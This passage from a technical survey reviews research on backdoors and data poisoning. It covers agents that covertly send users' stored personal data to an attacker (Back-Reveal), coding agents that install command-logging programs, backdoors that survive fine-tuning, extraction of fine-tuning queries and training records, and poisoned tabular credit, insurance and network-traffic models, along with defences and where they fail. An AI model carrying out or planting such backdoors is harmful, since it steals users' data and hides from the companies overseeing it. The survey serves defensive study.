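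One possible reason is the amount of clean training. Zhan and colleagues updated the weights 3,000 times, while Boisvert and colleagues' published settings imply only about 300 updates for their largest tool-use run. The tasks and models also differed, so this comparison can't show whether the amount of clean training was the reason.

Zhan and colleagues also worked out what helps a backdoor to survive. Let $L_b$ be the model's loss on examples of the backdoor, so that a low value means a strong backdoor. After one update on clean data, the new loss is approximately

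$$L_b' \approx L_b - \eta\, G_b^\top G_c$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the update, and $G_b$ and $G_c$ are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. If the gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and clean training strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposing directions, it weakens the backdoor. A backdoor should therefore last longer if it starts out strong and if its gradient agrees with that of ordinary training.

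An attacker who publishes a model can prepare it with both factors in mind, even without the company's data. When Zhan and colleagues did this to a 7-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate was 74% instead of 20% after clean fine-tuning, and 76% after reinforcement learning. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the preparation raised the final rate from 8% to 36%. The equation describes only one small update, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

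Training that targets backdoors can remove most of them, even if the defender doesn't know the trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) first trained a second backdoor, known to the defender, into agents that already had one. In 115 experiments, this step alone erased the original backdoor about 56% of the time and left it fully intact 15 times. In 19 cases, the old trigger set off the new behaviour. The researchers then trained the agents to behave normally when the second trigger appeared, which erased almost all the remaining original backdoors.

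### Back-Reveal and leaks over several turns

An agent that remembers its users has more to leak than the current conversation. In April 2026, Zhang and Pei presented Back-Reveal, a backdoor that sends this stored information to an attacker. It activates when a question contains a set of ordinary technical words. A leak then takes four steps:

1. The agent looks up what it has stored about the user, such as a name, a location and an email address. Helpful assistants often do this, so the call looks normal.
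2. The agent encodes the data and puts them into a web request that resembles a search for documentation. It sends this request together with a genuine search.
3. The attacker's server records the data and returns text that is relevant to the user's question.
4. The agent answers the question, using the results of both searches.

Because the leak leaves as a request for information, a filter that examines only the documents coming back would not see the stolen data.

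The attack worked on three open models with 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters, in versions for livestreamers, carers and students. In a sandbox with invented user data, the agent looked up the stored information and then contacted the attacker in 94% to 97% of tests with a one-word trigger and 98% to 99% with a five-word trigger. On 5,000 general questions, the attack activated by accident about 1% of the time with the one-word trigger and 0.1% with the five-word trigger. Scores on a test of ordinary conversation fell by less than 1%.

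Zhang and Pei assumed that the attacker fine-tunes the model and publishes it as a specialised assistant. They generated 125,000 poisoned examples for each of the three subjects. We can therefore learn little from their results about an attacker who can slip only a few examples into another developer's dataset.

#### How repeated turns add to the leak

The attacker can also use the server's replies to get information that the agent hasn't stored yet. For example, if the user's location is missing, the server might reply that the answer depends on the region, and the agent then asks the user where they live. The reply also contains more trigger words, which stay in the conversation and reactivate the backdoor at the next turn, whatever the user writes.

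Systems that rank and filter search results could remove such text. In Zhang and Pei's tests, text with an open request for personal details got past the ranking step and a further filter only 27% to 40% of the time, depending on the filter. When they trained another model to phrase the request as a factual remark, the text got through 81% to 87% of the time.

They did not measure the leak over a whole conversation but estimated it for a user with ten personal details, of which the agent sends at most two per turn. Let $s$ be the chance that the backdoor activates, $d$ the chance that the attacker's text reaches the model, and $c$ the chance that the user keeps cooperating. The formula in the paper for the expected number of details leaked after $T$ turns is

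$$E \approx \min\left(2 \sum_{t=1}^{T} (c\,s\,d)^t,\ 10\right)$$

The table shows that the published estimates for five turns are higher than those this formula gives with the paper's own rates. The ranges in the last column depend on whether the company uses a filter as well as ranking.

| Chance that the user cooperates at each turn | Published estimate | Result of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.8 details | 5.2 to 6.5 |
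| 75% | 5.2 details | 2.7 to 3.2 |
| 50% | 2.6 details | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| 25% | 0.8 details | 0.5 |

By either calculation, several turns reveal more than the two details revealed in a single turn if the user cooperates fully. Much of this advantage disappears if the user often ignores the questions or changes the subject. Zhang and Pei describe the figure for full cooperation as an upper bound.

### Tests with real agent software

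Benchmarks such as τ-Bench use simulated tools, and the researchers decide which ones the agent has. For the web tests, Boisvert and colleagues had to give the agent an extra action for sending data to other servers. A company that restricts outgoing connections would block this particular leak.

Coding agents usually already have a tool that can leak data, because they can run commands on the user's computer. Syros and colleagues tested backdoors in coding agents using three harnesses that programmers use: Claude Code, Codex and Pi. They fine-tuned open models with 4 and 9 billion parameters that reason in writing before they act. In one version, the trigger made the agent install a small program that sends every later command on the computer to the attacker, even after the agent has finished its work.

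The attack needed a lot of poisoned data. With one poisoned example for every four clean ones (a 25% poison rate), this version worked in more than 90% of tests on tasks like those in training. In unfamiliar code projects, it worked only 33% of the time on the smaller model and 58% on the larger. Doubling the poison rate raised these figures to 95% and 84%, respectively. Tests that resemble the training data can therefore overstate how reliably a backdoor would work in use.

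The backdoor also depended on what the model wrote in its reasoning. In the poisoned examples, the reasoning explicitly mentioned the trigger and the harmful command. When Syros and colleagues left out these remarks, the success rate in unfamiliar projects fell to 1% for the smaller model and 0% for the larger. Someone reading these models' reasoning might therefore notice the attack before it happens, though an attacker may not need such remarks in a model larger than these two.

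Syros and colleagues had made the poisoned examples with Claude Code, and the backdoor carried over only partly to other software.

| Model | Claude Code | Pi | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 97% | 74% | 37% |
| 9 billion parameters | 91% | 77% | 63% |

Codex expects commands in a different format, which probably explains its lower figures. An attacker who publishes a model can't know which harness a company will use, so results from a single harness may overstate the danger in others.

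These experiments used only open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Boisvert and colleagues found no decline in the attack's success up to that size, but none of the teams tried to plant a leak in the much larger commercial models that many companies use for their agents.

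## Leaking records from the training data

A model with no tools or database connection can still leak confidential records that it memorized in training. When an insurer's chatbot reads a policy file to answer a question, the insurer can stop a leak by deleting the file or restricting who can open it. But once the insurer has trained a model on the file, traces of it remain in the weights, and neither step affects them.

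Attackers who want training data pursue three main goals.

| Attack | What the attacker knows beforehand | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A complete record | Whether the model trained on it |
| Attribute inference | Most of a record | A missing value, such as marital status |
| Data extraction | Little, or only the text before a secret | The text or number itself |

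Membership in the training data can itself be sensitive, since taking part in a medical trial may reveal a diagnosis. *On the Privacy of LLMs* uses "attribute inference" in a second sense, for a model guessing personal details from text it reads while answering, which requires no memory of the person. Data extraction does depend on memory. In the same study, it worked better on larger models and on data that appeared repeatedly in training.

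### Truth Serum

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that someone who adds a few records to a training set can use them to expose other people's records. Earlier attacks of this kind needed more control, such as access to the training code.

Tramèr and colleagues added copies of the target record with a wrong label. The model learns the wrong label from these copies, but the genuine record, if it is in the training data, noticeably shifts the model's prediction towards the correct one. Adding many correctly labelled copies would not work, because the model would become confident about the record whether or not the original was in the data.

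For example, suppose a very simple fraud model gives each claim the majority label of the five most similar claims in its training data. An attacker wants to know whether a certain honest claim is in that data. The attacker adds four copies of the claim, two labelled honest and two labelled fraud, plus one almost identical claim labelled fraud. All other claims in the data are less similar to the honest claim than these five are.

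| Is the real claim in the training data? | Votes for "honest" | Votes for "fraud" | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3 | 2 | Honest |
| No | 2 | 3 | Fraud |

If the real claim is present, it and the four copies fill all five places. If it is absent, the almost identical claim takes the fifth place and decides the vote. The attacker can therefore learn whether the real claim is present by asking the model a single question.

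Neural networks respond less sharply, but their confidence still reveals whether a record was in the training data. For one picture of a ship, the unpoisoned models' confidence in the right label was 99.99% to 100% when they had trained on the picture and 99.98% to 100% when they hadn't. After the team added 16 mislabelled copies, confidence fell to between 0.4% and 28.5% for models trained on the original picture and between 0% and 2.4% for the others. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore showed that the original picture was in the training data.

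The table gives the main results. In the first two rows, the attacker mistakes only 0.1% of non-members for members, or 0.1% of people without the attribute for people who have it.

| Goal | Poison for each target | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise pictures used in training | 8 copies | 7% found | 59% found |
| Infer a person's gender from a model that predicts income | 16 copies | 1% found | 30% found |
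| Extract a six-digit number from a language model | 64 passages | 9,018 guesses (median) | 230 guesses (median) |

Each of the first two attacks poisoned less than 0.1% of the training data per target, and the third poisoned about 0.3%. Tramèr and colleagues describe the overall gain as one to two orders of magnitude, but it depends on the measure. The share of pictures found rose about eightfold. When the attacker wanted to find half of the members, the false-positive rate fell from 24% to 0.05%, a 480-fold improvement.

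The third result also relied on the attacker choosing the text that came before the secret. When that text was fixed, poisoning saved far fewer guesses.

Typical pictures were also vulnerable. Among the 5% that were hardest for the attacker to recognise without poisoning, adding four mislabelled copies of each picture raised the share the attacker found from 0.1% to 43%. In a separate test, two parties pooled their data and one mislabelled its entire half, which raised the share found across the other party's records from 9% to 16%. Cryptography that hides each party's data during joint training would not prevent this, because the attacker follows the protocol and only supplies bad data.

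The attack in Truth Serum uses no trigger, so it is triggerless poisoning rather than a backdoor. It also noticeably lowers the model's accuracy, which fell from 92% to 88% when the attack targeted 250 pictures at once.

Poisoning can also mislead membership tests. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) used it in *What Really is a Member?* to push the accuracy of existing tests for language models well below random guessing. A company using such a test to check whether a supplier trained a model on its documents could get the wrong answer.

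### Privacy backdoors in downloaded models

In 2024, two teams moved the attack earlier, to the pretrained model. The attacker publishes a model that leaks the private data a company later uses to fine-tune it, so the attack works without poisoning the company's own dataset.

Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, made a language model memorise a list of target records before release. Fine-tuning on a company's data reinforces the model's memory of any target records in that data, while its memory of the others fades. The attacker then compares the probabilities the fine-tuned model assigns to the records to infer which ones the company's data include.

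They tested this on a model with 125 million parameters, using personal records that each appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data. When 1% of records outside that data were wrongly flagged as being in it, the share of records correctly identified as being in it rose from 4.9% to 87.4%. For invented patient records among medical notes, the share rose from 2.4% to 93.3%. The finished models performed their normal task as well as before. Fine-tuning only a small adapter cut the attack's success to 32.6%, and doing so with the model's weights rounded to four bits cut it to 4.9%. The attack also requires token probabilities from the company's system, although those for the five most likely tokens at each step were enough to identify 44.8% of the records.

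Feng and Tramèr (2024), in a second paper called *Privacy Backdoors*, went further and recovered whole records. They edited a model's weights to create "data traps", units that each capture one training record. A trap computes $h = \max(0,\ w^\top x + b)$ and stays at zero for almost every input. When a record $\hat{x}$ activates it, one training step of size $\eta$ changes its weights by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\, g\, \hat{x}, \qquad \Delta b = -\eta\, g$$

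where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$. Dividing the first change by the second gives $\hat{x}$, the record itself. The same step normally pushes the trap's output below zero for all later inputs, so nothing overwrites the record during the rest of training.

The attack worked on small transformers that classify pictures or questions, and it recovered dozens of records, some nearly word for word. But the attacker had to read the finished model's weights, which a company that offers only a chatbot doesn't publish. Feng and Tramèr could tell with certainty whether a chosen record was in the data using only queries, but they recovered full records this way only from simple networks. They also left out runs in which a trap failed to close and ruined the model.

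The survey *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2024) describes a third design, PreCurious, which prepares the model to overfit quickly on private data while appearing to learn slowly. The company therefore trains the model for longer, and it memorises more of the data.

### Recovering a company's fine-tuning queries

None of these attacks lets an outsider collect unknown text from an ordinary chatbot. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, presented at the ICLR conference, achieved this with a backdoor. It recovers the queries in a company's fine-tuning data, which may be real customers' questions. The attack has four steps:

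1. The publisher of an open model trains it on ordinary examples, plus some in which a secret instruction names a first word. The right answer is a query from the publisher's own training data that begins with that word.
2. The publisher adds examples with first words that don't occur in the data, for which the right answer is a refusal. This teaches the model to invent less.
3. A company downloads the model and fine-tunes it on private pairs of queries and answers.
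4. The publisher sends the secret instruction to the company's chatbot with many common first words and collects the replies.

The model repeats the company's queries even though the publisher never saw them, because it learned to output whatever queries it was trained on. The RAG backdoors that copy unseen documents generalise in the same way. Here, though, the text comes from the model's weights, so the leak works only if the company trained the model to predict the queries as well as the answers. A widely used fine-tuning library trains models this way by default.

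Zhang and colleagues compared each reply $r$ with the real query $x$ that shared the longest opening passage $p$ with it:

$$\text{match ratio} = \frac{2\,|p|}{|x| + |r|}$$

The bars stand for length in tokens. If a query and a reply both have 20 tokens and the first 15 agree, the ratio is 75%. The researchers fine-tuned four models on 5,000 examples from each of two public datasets, Dolly (general instructions) and Finance. The table shows the best match among ten replies, averaged over first words that occur in the data.

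| Model | Dolly, no backdoor | Dolly, backdoor | Finance, no backdoor | Finance, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 23.5% | 49.4% | 19.4% | 38.4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 27.4% | 63.5% | 31.6% | 71.6% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 29.8% | 81.5% | 28.5% | 67.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 33.0% | 81.3% | 38.2% | 76.5% |

In a realistic test where the attacker guessed the first words from public datasets, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of the 5,000 queries word for word. Guessing works because people begin their requests in similar ways. The 50 most common first words covered 88.5% of the Dolly queries and 96.4% of the Finance queries. When the attacker knew every first word and how many queries began with it, recovery from the largest model reached 94.9%.

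To get these figures, the researchers collected 2,000 replies for each word they kept, so 50 words could require 100,000 requests. A limit on requests would slow the attack but not stop it, since 15,000 replies from the 7-billion-parameter model were enough to recover 39.6% of the Dolly queries, compared with 5.0% without the backdoor.

The attacker gets only the queries but can submit them to the chatbot for answers. The backdoor did not lower the models' scores on general tests.

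#### Which defences worked

The next table gives the average match ratio, rather than the best of ten, for the 7-billion-parameter model on Dolly.

| What the company does | Average match ratio |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 29.8% |
| Fine-tunes only a small adapter | 30.6% |
| Rounds the finished model's weights to eight bits | 30.2% |
| Adds 1,000 safety examples | 33.9% |
| Trains on the answers only, not the queries | 5.2% |
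| Ordinary fine-tuning of a model without the backdoor | 13.4% |

Longer fine-tuning made the leak worse. In one experiment, the average match rose from about 10% after one pass through the data to 63% after ten, because the model learned the company's queries better.

A company can also ask the model to repeat its training queries and see whether it does so unusually well. This test exposed a backdoor whose secret instruction was a plain request, but missed one whose instruction was meaningless. In the second case, the plain request recovered 6.2% of the queries, close to the 4.6% for a clean model.

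Zhang and colleagues conclude that no defence worked without serious drawbacks. They note that the attack fails when the model is trained only on the answers, but they don't count this as a defence. Companies could do this by changing a simple setting. However, the researchers did not measure how it affects the model's quality, and it would not protect confidential details in the answers.

### Leaks caused by other contributors

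Even a clean model from a trusted publisher can learn to leak data during fine-tuning. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) start with a clean model and let an attacker add a few examples to the fine-tuning data, as a user could if a service trained on its conversations. Some of these examples ask for a question on a given topic and give one as the answer. The fine-tuned model then tends to answer similar requests with other contributors' questions.

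The researchers added 100 poisoned examples to 5,040 clean ones, so about 2% of all examples were poisoned. They also rebuilt the publisher's backdoor for comparison. The table shows the share of other people's mathematics questions that each attack recovered almost word for word.

| Model | No attack | Publisher's backdoor | 100 poisoned contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 1.8% | 3.9% | 6.5% |
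| Llama, 8 billion | 2.3% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| Mistral, 12 billion | 1.9% | 2.2% | 4.5% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 2.4% | 2.3% | 8.4% |

With only 50 poisoned examples, the rate for the largest model was 8.8%, 3.71 times the rate without an attack. When the attacker could write only the requests and the company's chatbot wrote the answers, the rate for the same model was 3.5%.

The publisher's backdoor did far worse here than the 76.3% in the original study. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned for three passes instead of five and collected about 40,000 replies in total, and both choices reduce recovery. With more requests, their own attack recovered 19.3% from the 7-billion-parameter model. The subject probably doesn't explain the gap, because Zhang and colleagues also got close matches on mathematics problems. Neither study's percentage can be taken as a company's own risk, which depends on how long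 the company trains its model and how many questions it lets a stranger ask.

Filtering the contributions helped little. The best of the four detectors caught 39% of the poisoned examples, and 63% of what it flagged was harmless. A language model used to rate each example's quality and safety caught 4%. Training only on the answers reduced the leak, but in most settings the poisoned models still leaked more than clean ones trained the same way.

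#### Keys and account numbers

Questions are easier to recover than isolated passwords or account numbers, which have no predictable opening. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) hid invented secrets in fine-tuning data, and the publisher's backdoor recovered none of them.

Their own attack recovered more than 98%, but it relied on malicious code that came with the downloaded model. The code looked for secrets during training and made the model memorise them. This differs from data poisoning, and it works even if the company trains on a computer with no internet connection. Four code scanners did not flag the code. The most direct protection is to refuse to run code supplied with a model.

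### Why an ordinary backdoor does not reveal membership

Goto, Ashizawa and colleagues (2023) found in *Do Backdoors Assist Membership Inference Attacks?* that not every backdoor makes a picture classifier leak its training data. They poisoned 250 target pictures 16 times each, using either Truth Serum or a backdoor. Randomly guessing whether a picture was in the training data would be right 50% of the time.

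| Poison | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Correct guesses about membership |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 58.3% |
| Truth Serum | 84.7% | 95.1% |
| BadNets backdoor | 90.8% | 53.7% |
| TaCT, a harder-to-detect backdoor | 90.8% | 51.3% |

Two other backdoors did no better, but those models had learned their main task badly, so they are weak evidence.

An ordinary backdoor ties the wrong label to a trigger and doesn't change how the model treats unaltered pictures. This keeps the backdoor hidden but also makes it useless for leaking training records. Truth Serum instead attaches the wrong label to an unaltered picture, which turns that picture into an exception.

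The privacy backdoors are consistent with this result, because they were designed to change how the model memorizes later data or to make it output that data. This evidence suggests that a backdoor that approves fraudulent claims would not also reveal whose claims the insurer used for training. However, Goto and colleagues used a single image dataset, so the result may not hold for every language model.

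### What differential privacy can and cannot prevent

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can influence a model. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that differ in one record, and $M$ a training method that includes some randomness. The method is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

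A small privacy budget, $\varepsilon$, means that training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model without the record. The term $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for this guarantee to fail. The usual training method achieves the guarantee by capping each record's gradient and adding random noise to the sum of the gradients.

Differential privacy directly limits membership inference. Ignoring $\delta$, an attacker who wrongly labels 0.1% of non-members as members can correctly identify at most $0.1e^{\varepsilon}$% of members.

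| Privacy budget $\varepsilon$ | Most members an attacker could find |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 8 | Almost 100% |

The limit holds for any training data, including poisoned data, and for any pretrained model. A small budget therefore restricts what both Truth Serum and the privacy backdoors can leak. Many developers choose a large budget because they expect real attacks to leak much less than the limit. Feng and Tramèr showed that this is unsafe with an untrusted pretrained model, because their backdoor leaked nearly as much as the limit allows.

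In practice, the noise considerably reduces the model's performance. Zhang and colleagues applied differential privacy to an 8-billion-parameter model with the query-stealing backdoor and got these results on mathematics problems.

| Privacy budget $\varepsilon$ | Average match ratio | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 50.9% | 14.0% |
| 100 | 1.3% | 4.6% |
| 8 | 1.0% | 2.2% |
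| 4 | 0.9% | 1.2% |

Even a budget of 100, which guarantees practically nothing, stopped this attack, but a stronger one might succeed at the same setting. Li and colleagues also stopped their attack with a budget of 4, though the model lost more than half of what it had gained from fine-tuning. They add that malicious model code could switch the protection off.

A less demanding substitute is to cap each record's loss without adding noise. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests, a moderate cap weakened the attack on chosen pictures but not the attack in which one party poisons half of the data. A strict cap reduced accuracy from 91% to 87%.

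Differential privacy also doesn't prevent some leaks. It protects one record at a time, so if a customer's details appear in ten records, the effective privacy budget for that customer is up to ten times as large. It doesn't hide facts that follow from general patterns. For example, Tramèr and colleagues could guess people's gender better from ordinary correlations in the data than by attacking an unpoisoned model. It applies only to training data, so it doesn't stop leaks of retrieved documents.

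## Wrong outputs from models that score tables of records

Most of the leaks described so far came from models that write text. Banks and insurers also use models that read one row of a table and return a number, such as a credit score, a probability of fraud, a premium or an expected claim. Such a model can leak little information, but its output directly affects who gets money. For example, a backdoor in a credit model can get a loan approved for someone who will probably default.

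### How tables differ from images and text

An attacker has less freedom to alter a customer record than a photograph or an email, where a sticker or a phrase can go almost anywhere. Every field in the record has a fixed meaning and its own range of values, so an age of 200 would reveal the attack. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) add in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* that many values exclude each other, since a customer can't live in two cities at once. Columns also have no meaningful order, so a table has no equivalent of a small pattern in the corner of a picture.

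The attacker must also decide in advance which people or claims should benefit from the backdoor, and build the trigger from values that they really have or can safely invent. Kühlem and colleagues point out that an applicant for health insurance can slightly misstate their weight, but that a false age can invalidate the contract.

Preprocessing can also remove a field that the trigger needs. The vehicle-fraud data in the insurance study had 32 columns. For the neural network, the researchers removed identification numbers, several dates and every column with almost no correlation with fraud, which left 21 inputs.

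Data preparation can also help the attacker. The researchers replaced each make of car with the percentage of its past claims that were fraudulent. Suppose a rare make has three claims, one of them fraudulent, which gives it a value of 33%. If an attacker adds 40 claims for that make, all marked as honest, and the company recalculates the percentage, the value falls to about 2%. Every later claim for that make then looks safer before the model processes it.

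### How ordinary values become a trigger

A decision tree sorts records with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the customer smokes or lives in a certain city. Records that pass the same tests end up in the same group, called a leaf. In a simple tree that predicts amounts, the prediction for a leaf is the average of its training records. If a leaf contains $m$ genuine records with an average claim of $\bar{y}$, and an attacker adds $k$ records with a claim of $p$, the prediction becomes

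$$\frac{m\,\bar{y} + k\,p}{m + k}$$

Suppose three genuine customers share a certain city, disease and occupation, and their claims average €30,000. Three poisoned records with claims of €12,000 lower the prediction to €21,000. If 300 genuine customers shared the same values, the same three records would lower it only to about €29,800. Rare combinations are therefore easier to poison. Companies often use boosted trees, in which each small tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones, so the model can approach the attacker's value in small steps.

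A neural network can represent the same combination with a single unit. Let $x_{\text{city}}$ and $x_{\text{job}}$ be 1 if the customer has the chosen city and occupation, and 0 otherwise. The unit

$$h = \max(0,\ x_{\text{city}} + x_{\text{job}} - 1)$$

equals 1 only when both values are present. If training gives $h$ a large negative weight in the final sum, the predicted claim drops for customers with both values and stays the same for everyone else. In practice the network may spread this rule over many units.

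### The insurance study

In December 2024, Kühlem and colleagues at Debeka and the University of Koblenz tested such triggers on two public insurance datasets. They trained a set of boosted trees and a neural network on each dataset.

| | Health insurance | Vehicle insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Model's output | Amount of a customer's claims | Whether a claim is fraudulent |
| Clean training records | 11,123 | 12,335 |
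| Most poisoned records added | 30 | 1,000 |
| Poison rate, against clean records only | 0.27% | 8.1% |
| Weights and other adjustable numbers in the neural network | 52,291 | 701 |
| Smallest number of records allowed in a tree's leaf | 27 | 170 |

#### Health claims

The health data had 12 fields for each customer, including age, weight, smoking, city and occupation. Claims ranged from 1,122 to 63,770. The researchers designed three poisoned records, each describing a smoker with diabetes but listing a claim of only 12,645. Three to five fields in each record formed the trigger. In one series of tests, the researchers added exact copies of a record. In another, they varied most of the fields outside the trigger from copy to copy, which makes the poison harder to spot.

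Adding a single record halved the predicted claim for that record in both kinds of model. The overall root mean squared error was about 2,200 before the attack and showed no trend as the researchers added up to 30 records.

The median prediction for the 20 test records that shared the trigger fell quickly too, so the models had not just memorised one record. When the poisoned records varied, the boosted trees' prediction for the original record fell more slowly. The trigger still worked after a few poisoned records were added, and all three patterns succeeded.

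A careful check might catch these records. One of them originally gave the customer's age as 74, although nobody in the dataset was older than 64. The health data is of unknown origin, so it may not resemble a real insurer's records.

#### Fraud detection

The fraud models were much harder to influence. Even with exact copies, the researchers usually needed at least 200 records to get the model to classify the copied claim as honest. The most successful pattern included a make of car that appeared only three times in the training data. Forty copies of a claim with this pattern changed the neural network's answer for that claim, but they needed more than 200 to reliably affect other claims with the same pattern.

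When the poisoned records varied, all three patterns failed against the boosted trees. One pattern had some effect on the neural network, but the effect was unreliable even with 1,000 added records. Precision and recall, the usual measures of a fraud model's quality, stayed constant throughout.

Kühlem and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. The health data had fewer fields, and some influential ones had rare values that suited a trigger. The health models were also more complex. The researchers had tuned the fraud models to miss as little fraud as possible, so these models needed strong evidence to classify a claim as honest. On the test data, the boosted trees caught 88 of 92 frauds but also flagged 639 of 1,450 honest claims.

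The published settings support this last explanation. In training, each fraudulent record counted about 60 times as much as an honest one for the boosted trees, and 16 times as much for the neural network, so the records an attacker adds marked as honest carry less weight. The minimum leaf size probably mattered too. The boosted trees for fraud could give a pattern its own leaf only if at least 170 records shared it. The minimum was 20 in the more complex version, which was far easier to poison.

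Kühlem and colleagues consider the risk from outsiders fairly low for models that an insurer uses internally, because getting false records into the training data is probably harder than designing them. An employee with access to the data could insert them much more easily.

### Transformers and boosted trees on larger tables

Pleiter and colleagues tested backdoors on much larger datasets, with 100,000 to 11 million records about loans, forests, particle physics and astronomy. They attacked three neural networks built for tables (TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer) and repeated the main tests on XGBoost, a widely used form of boosted trees. They report poison rates relative to the size of the original training set.

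The simplest trigger tested was a value slightly outside a field's normal range, which a basic range check would catch. At a poison rate of 3%, the attack success rate was close to 100% for every field but one. At lower rates, the choice of field mattered a great deal, and a poorly chosen field could need at least 20 times as much poison as a well-chosen one. Fields with tightly clustered values tended to work better than those with evenly spread values.

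The more realistic trigger set three important fields to their most common values. Each value is ordinary, so checking one field at a time doesn't reveal the trigger, but the researchers confirmed that no clean record had all three. The trigger also worked nearly 100% of the time in most tests, including on XGBoost, at poison rates of up to 3%. Among the three neural networks, the lowest average success rate was 90%, for SAINT on the astronomy data. The models' accuracy on clean data barely changed.

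The success rate on the particle-physics data is misleading, however. The three common values already made a clean model predict the attacker's category in most cases, so the backdoor added little.

In a table of 589,000 loans, a 3% poisoning rate means more than 17,000 records, more than a branch or broker could realistically add. The large number of poisoned records may help explain why the attack succeeded here and mostly failed in the insurance fraud models, where the researchers stopped at 1,000 records. Some triggers needed far fewer. When the trigger was an out-of-range value, 37 poisoned records were enough for TabNet on the forest data.

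#### Poisoned records with correct labels

Pleiter and colleagues also tried an attack that leaves every label correct. In a credit model, the attacker would take loans that customers repaid and set one field to the trigger value. That value then appears only in good loans in the training data, so the model learns to treat it as a sign of a good loan. A bank that checks each outcome against its payment records would find no mistakes.

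This worked more than 90% of the time in most experiments. It needed about twice the poison rate on the loan and physics data, and 121 records instead of 37 for TabNet on the forest data. It did badly with SAINT on datasets with more than two categories. All these tests used an out-of-range value, so they don't show whether an attack using both correct labels and ordinary values would work.

#### Defences

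Spectral Signatures, which looks for training records that stand out in the model's internal calculations, was the best of the three defences that Pleiter and colleagues tested. It separated most poisoned records from clean ones. But it mostly failed when the attacker used the values most common among records in the target category, which made the poisoned records look more like genuine members of that category.

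Fine-Pruning, which removes the least active units from a neural network and then retrains it on clean data, cut the attack success rate on the forest data from 99.7% to 4.2%, but accuracy on clean data fell from 95.4% to 92.1%. A third defence, which tried many values in each field to find the trigger, had trouble because a single important field, such as the altitude of a forest, can legitimately determine a clean model's answer.

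### CatBack

Triggers made from common values don't work on every table. *CatBack* (November 2025) searches for a more effective trigger. The attacker first converts categories, such as occupations, into numbers so that the search can cover every field at once. The attacker then finds one set of changes that pushes many different records towards the chosen answer, applies it to the poisoned records and converts the results back to ordinary values. Two poisoned records can end up with different values because they started with different ones, so defenders can't look for a fixed combination.

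The researchers tested this attack on five datasets, including census incomes, a bank's marketing calls and credit card fraud, at poison rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. The paper defines the rate relative to clean records, but in the experiments the attacker altered existing records, so the rates here are shares of the whole training set. At the 1% rate, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in most cases. The table compares the attack with Pleiter and colleagues' common-value trigger at a rate of 2%.

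| Data | FT-Transformer, common values | FT-Transformer, CatBack | XGBoost, common values | XGBoost, CatBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 15.2% | 99.6% | 18.6% | 99.5% |
| Bank marketing | 28.8% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| Card fraud | 99.9% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The attacker used a different model to design the trigger for XGBoost, so the attack doesn't require knowing which model the company will train. It also worked on Google's Vertex AI, a commercial service that cleans data and trains models automatically, with a success rate between 97% and 100% on all five datasets. The service gave no warning.

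These figures probably overstate the poison's effect. The attacker chose changes that pushed a clean model towards the desired answer, so some altered records would produce that answer without any poisoning. The main results do not include the success rate on clean models for comparison. The changes can also affect fields such as race or family relationship, which an applicant can't freely alter.

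An attacker who could see only 10% of the data did nearly as well on the three largest datasets. On the bank marketing data, which had just 11,162 records, the success rate fell to between 52% and 83%, depending on the model.

#### What the defences missed

Spectral Signatures failed against CatBack in more than 75% of cases, even though the researchers gave it the poison rate. Neural Cleanse and Beatrix, two methods for detecting backdoored models, detected none in any test. Fine-Pruning gave mixed results. On the card fraud data, it cut the attack's success rate to 0.15% for FT-Transformer but left it at 91% for SAINT.

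General tools for finding unusual records did no better. The census data contained 520 poisoned records and 25,528 clean ones. Isolation Forest flagged 520 records, all clean. DBSCAN found 94 of the poisoned records but also flagged 14,204 clean ones, more than half of the total.

Retraining on changed data sometimes weakened the backdoor. The researchers shifted the values in a quarter of the columns to imitate a changing population, then retrained the models. On the census data, the attack then succeeded 19% of the time against TabNet but still 99% of the time against SAINT. A company therefore can't rely on regular retraining to remove this kind of backdoor.

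### Models that read example rows at run time

A tabular foundation model comes already trained, mostly on artificial tables. A company gives it labelled rows, such as past claims and their outcomes, together with a new row. The model predicts the new row's outcome from these examples, called its context, without any training on the company's data. An attacker who can change the context doesn't have to wait for the company to train anything.

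In November 2026, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues planted a backdoor in the example rows that two models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, used to separate harmful network traffic from normal traffic (*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*). They put a trigger in some of the rows and labelled those rows as normal. With 10 of 2,000 rows poisoned (0.5%), the models classified 96% to 100% of harmful traffic that carried the trigger as normal. At higher poison rates, accuracy on traffic without the trigger stayed above 99.8%.

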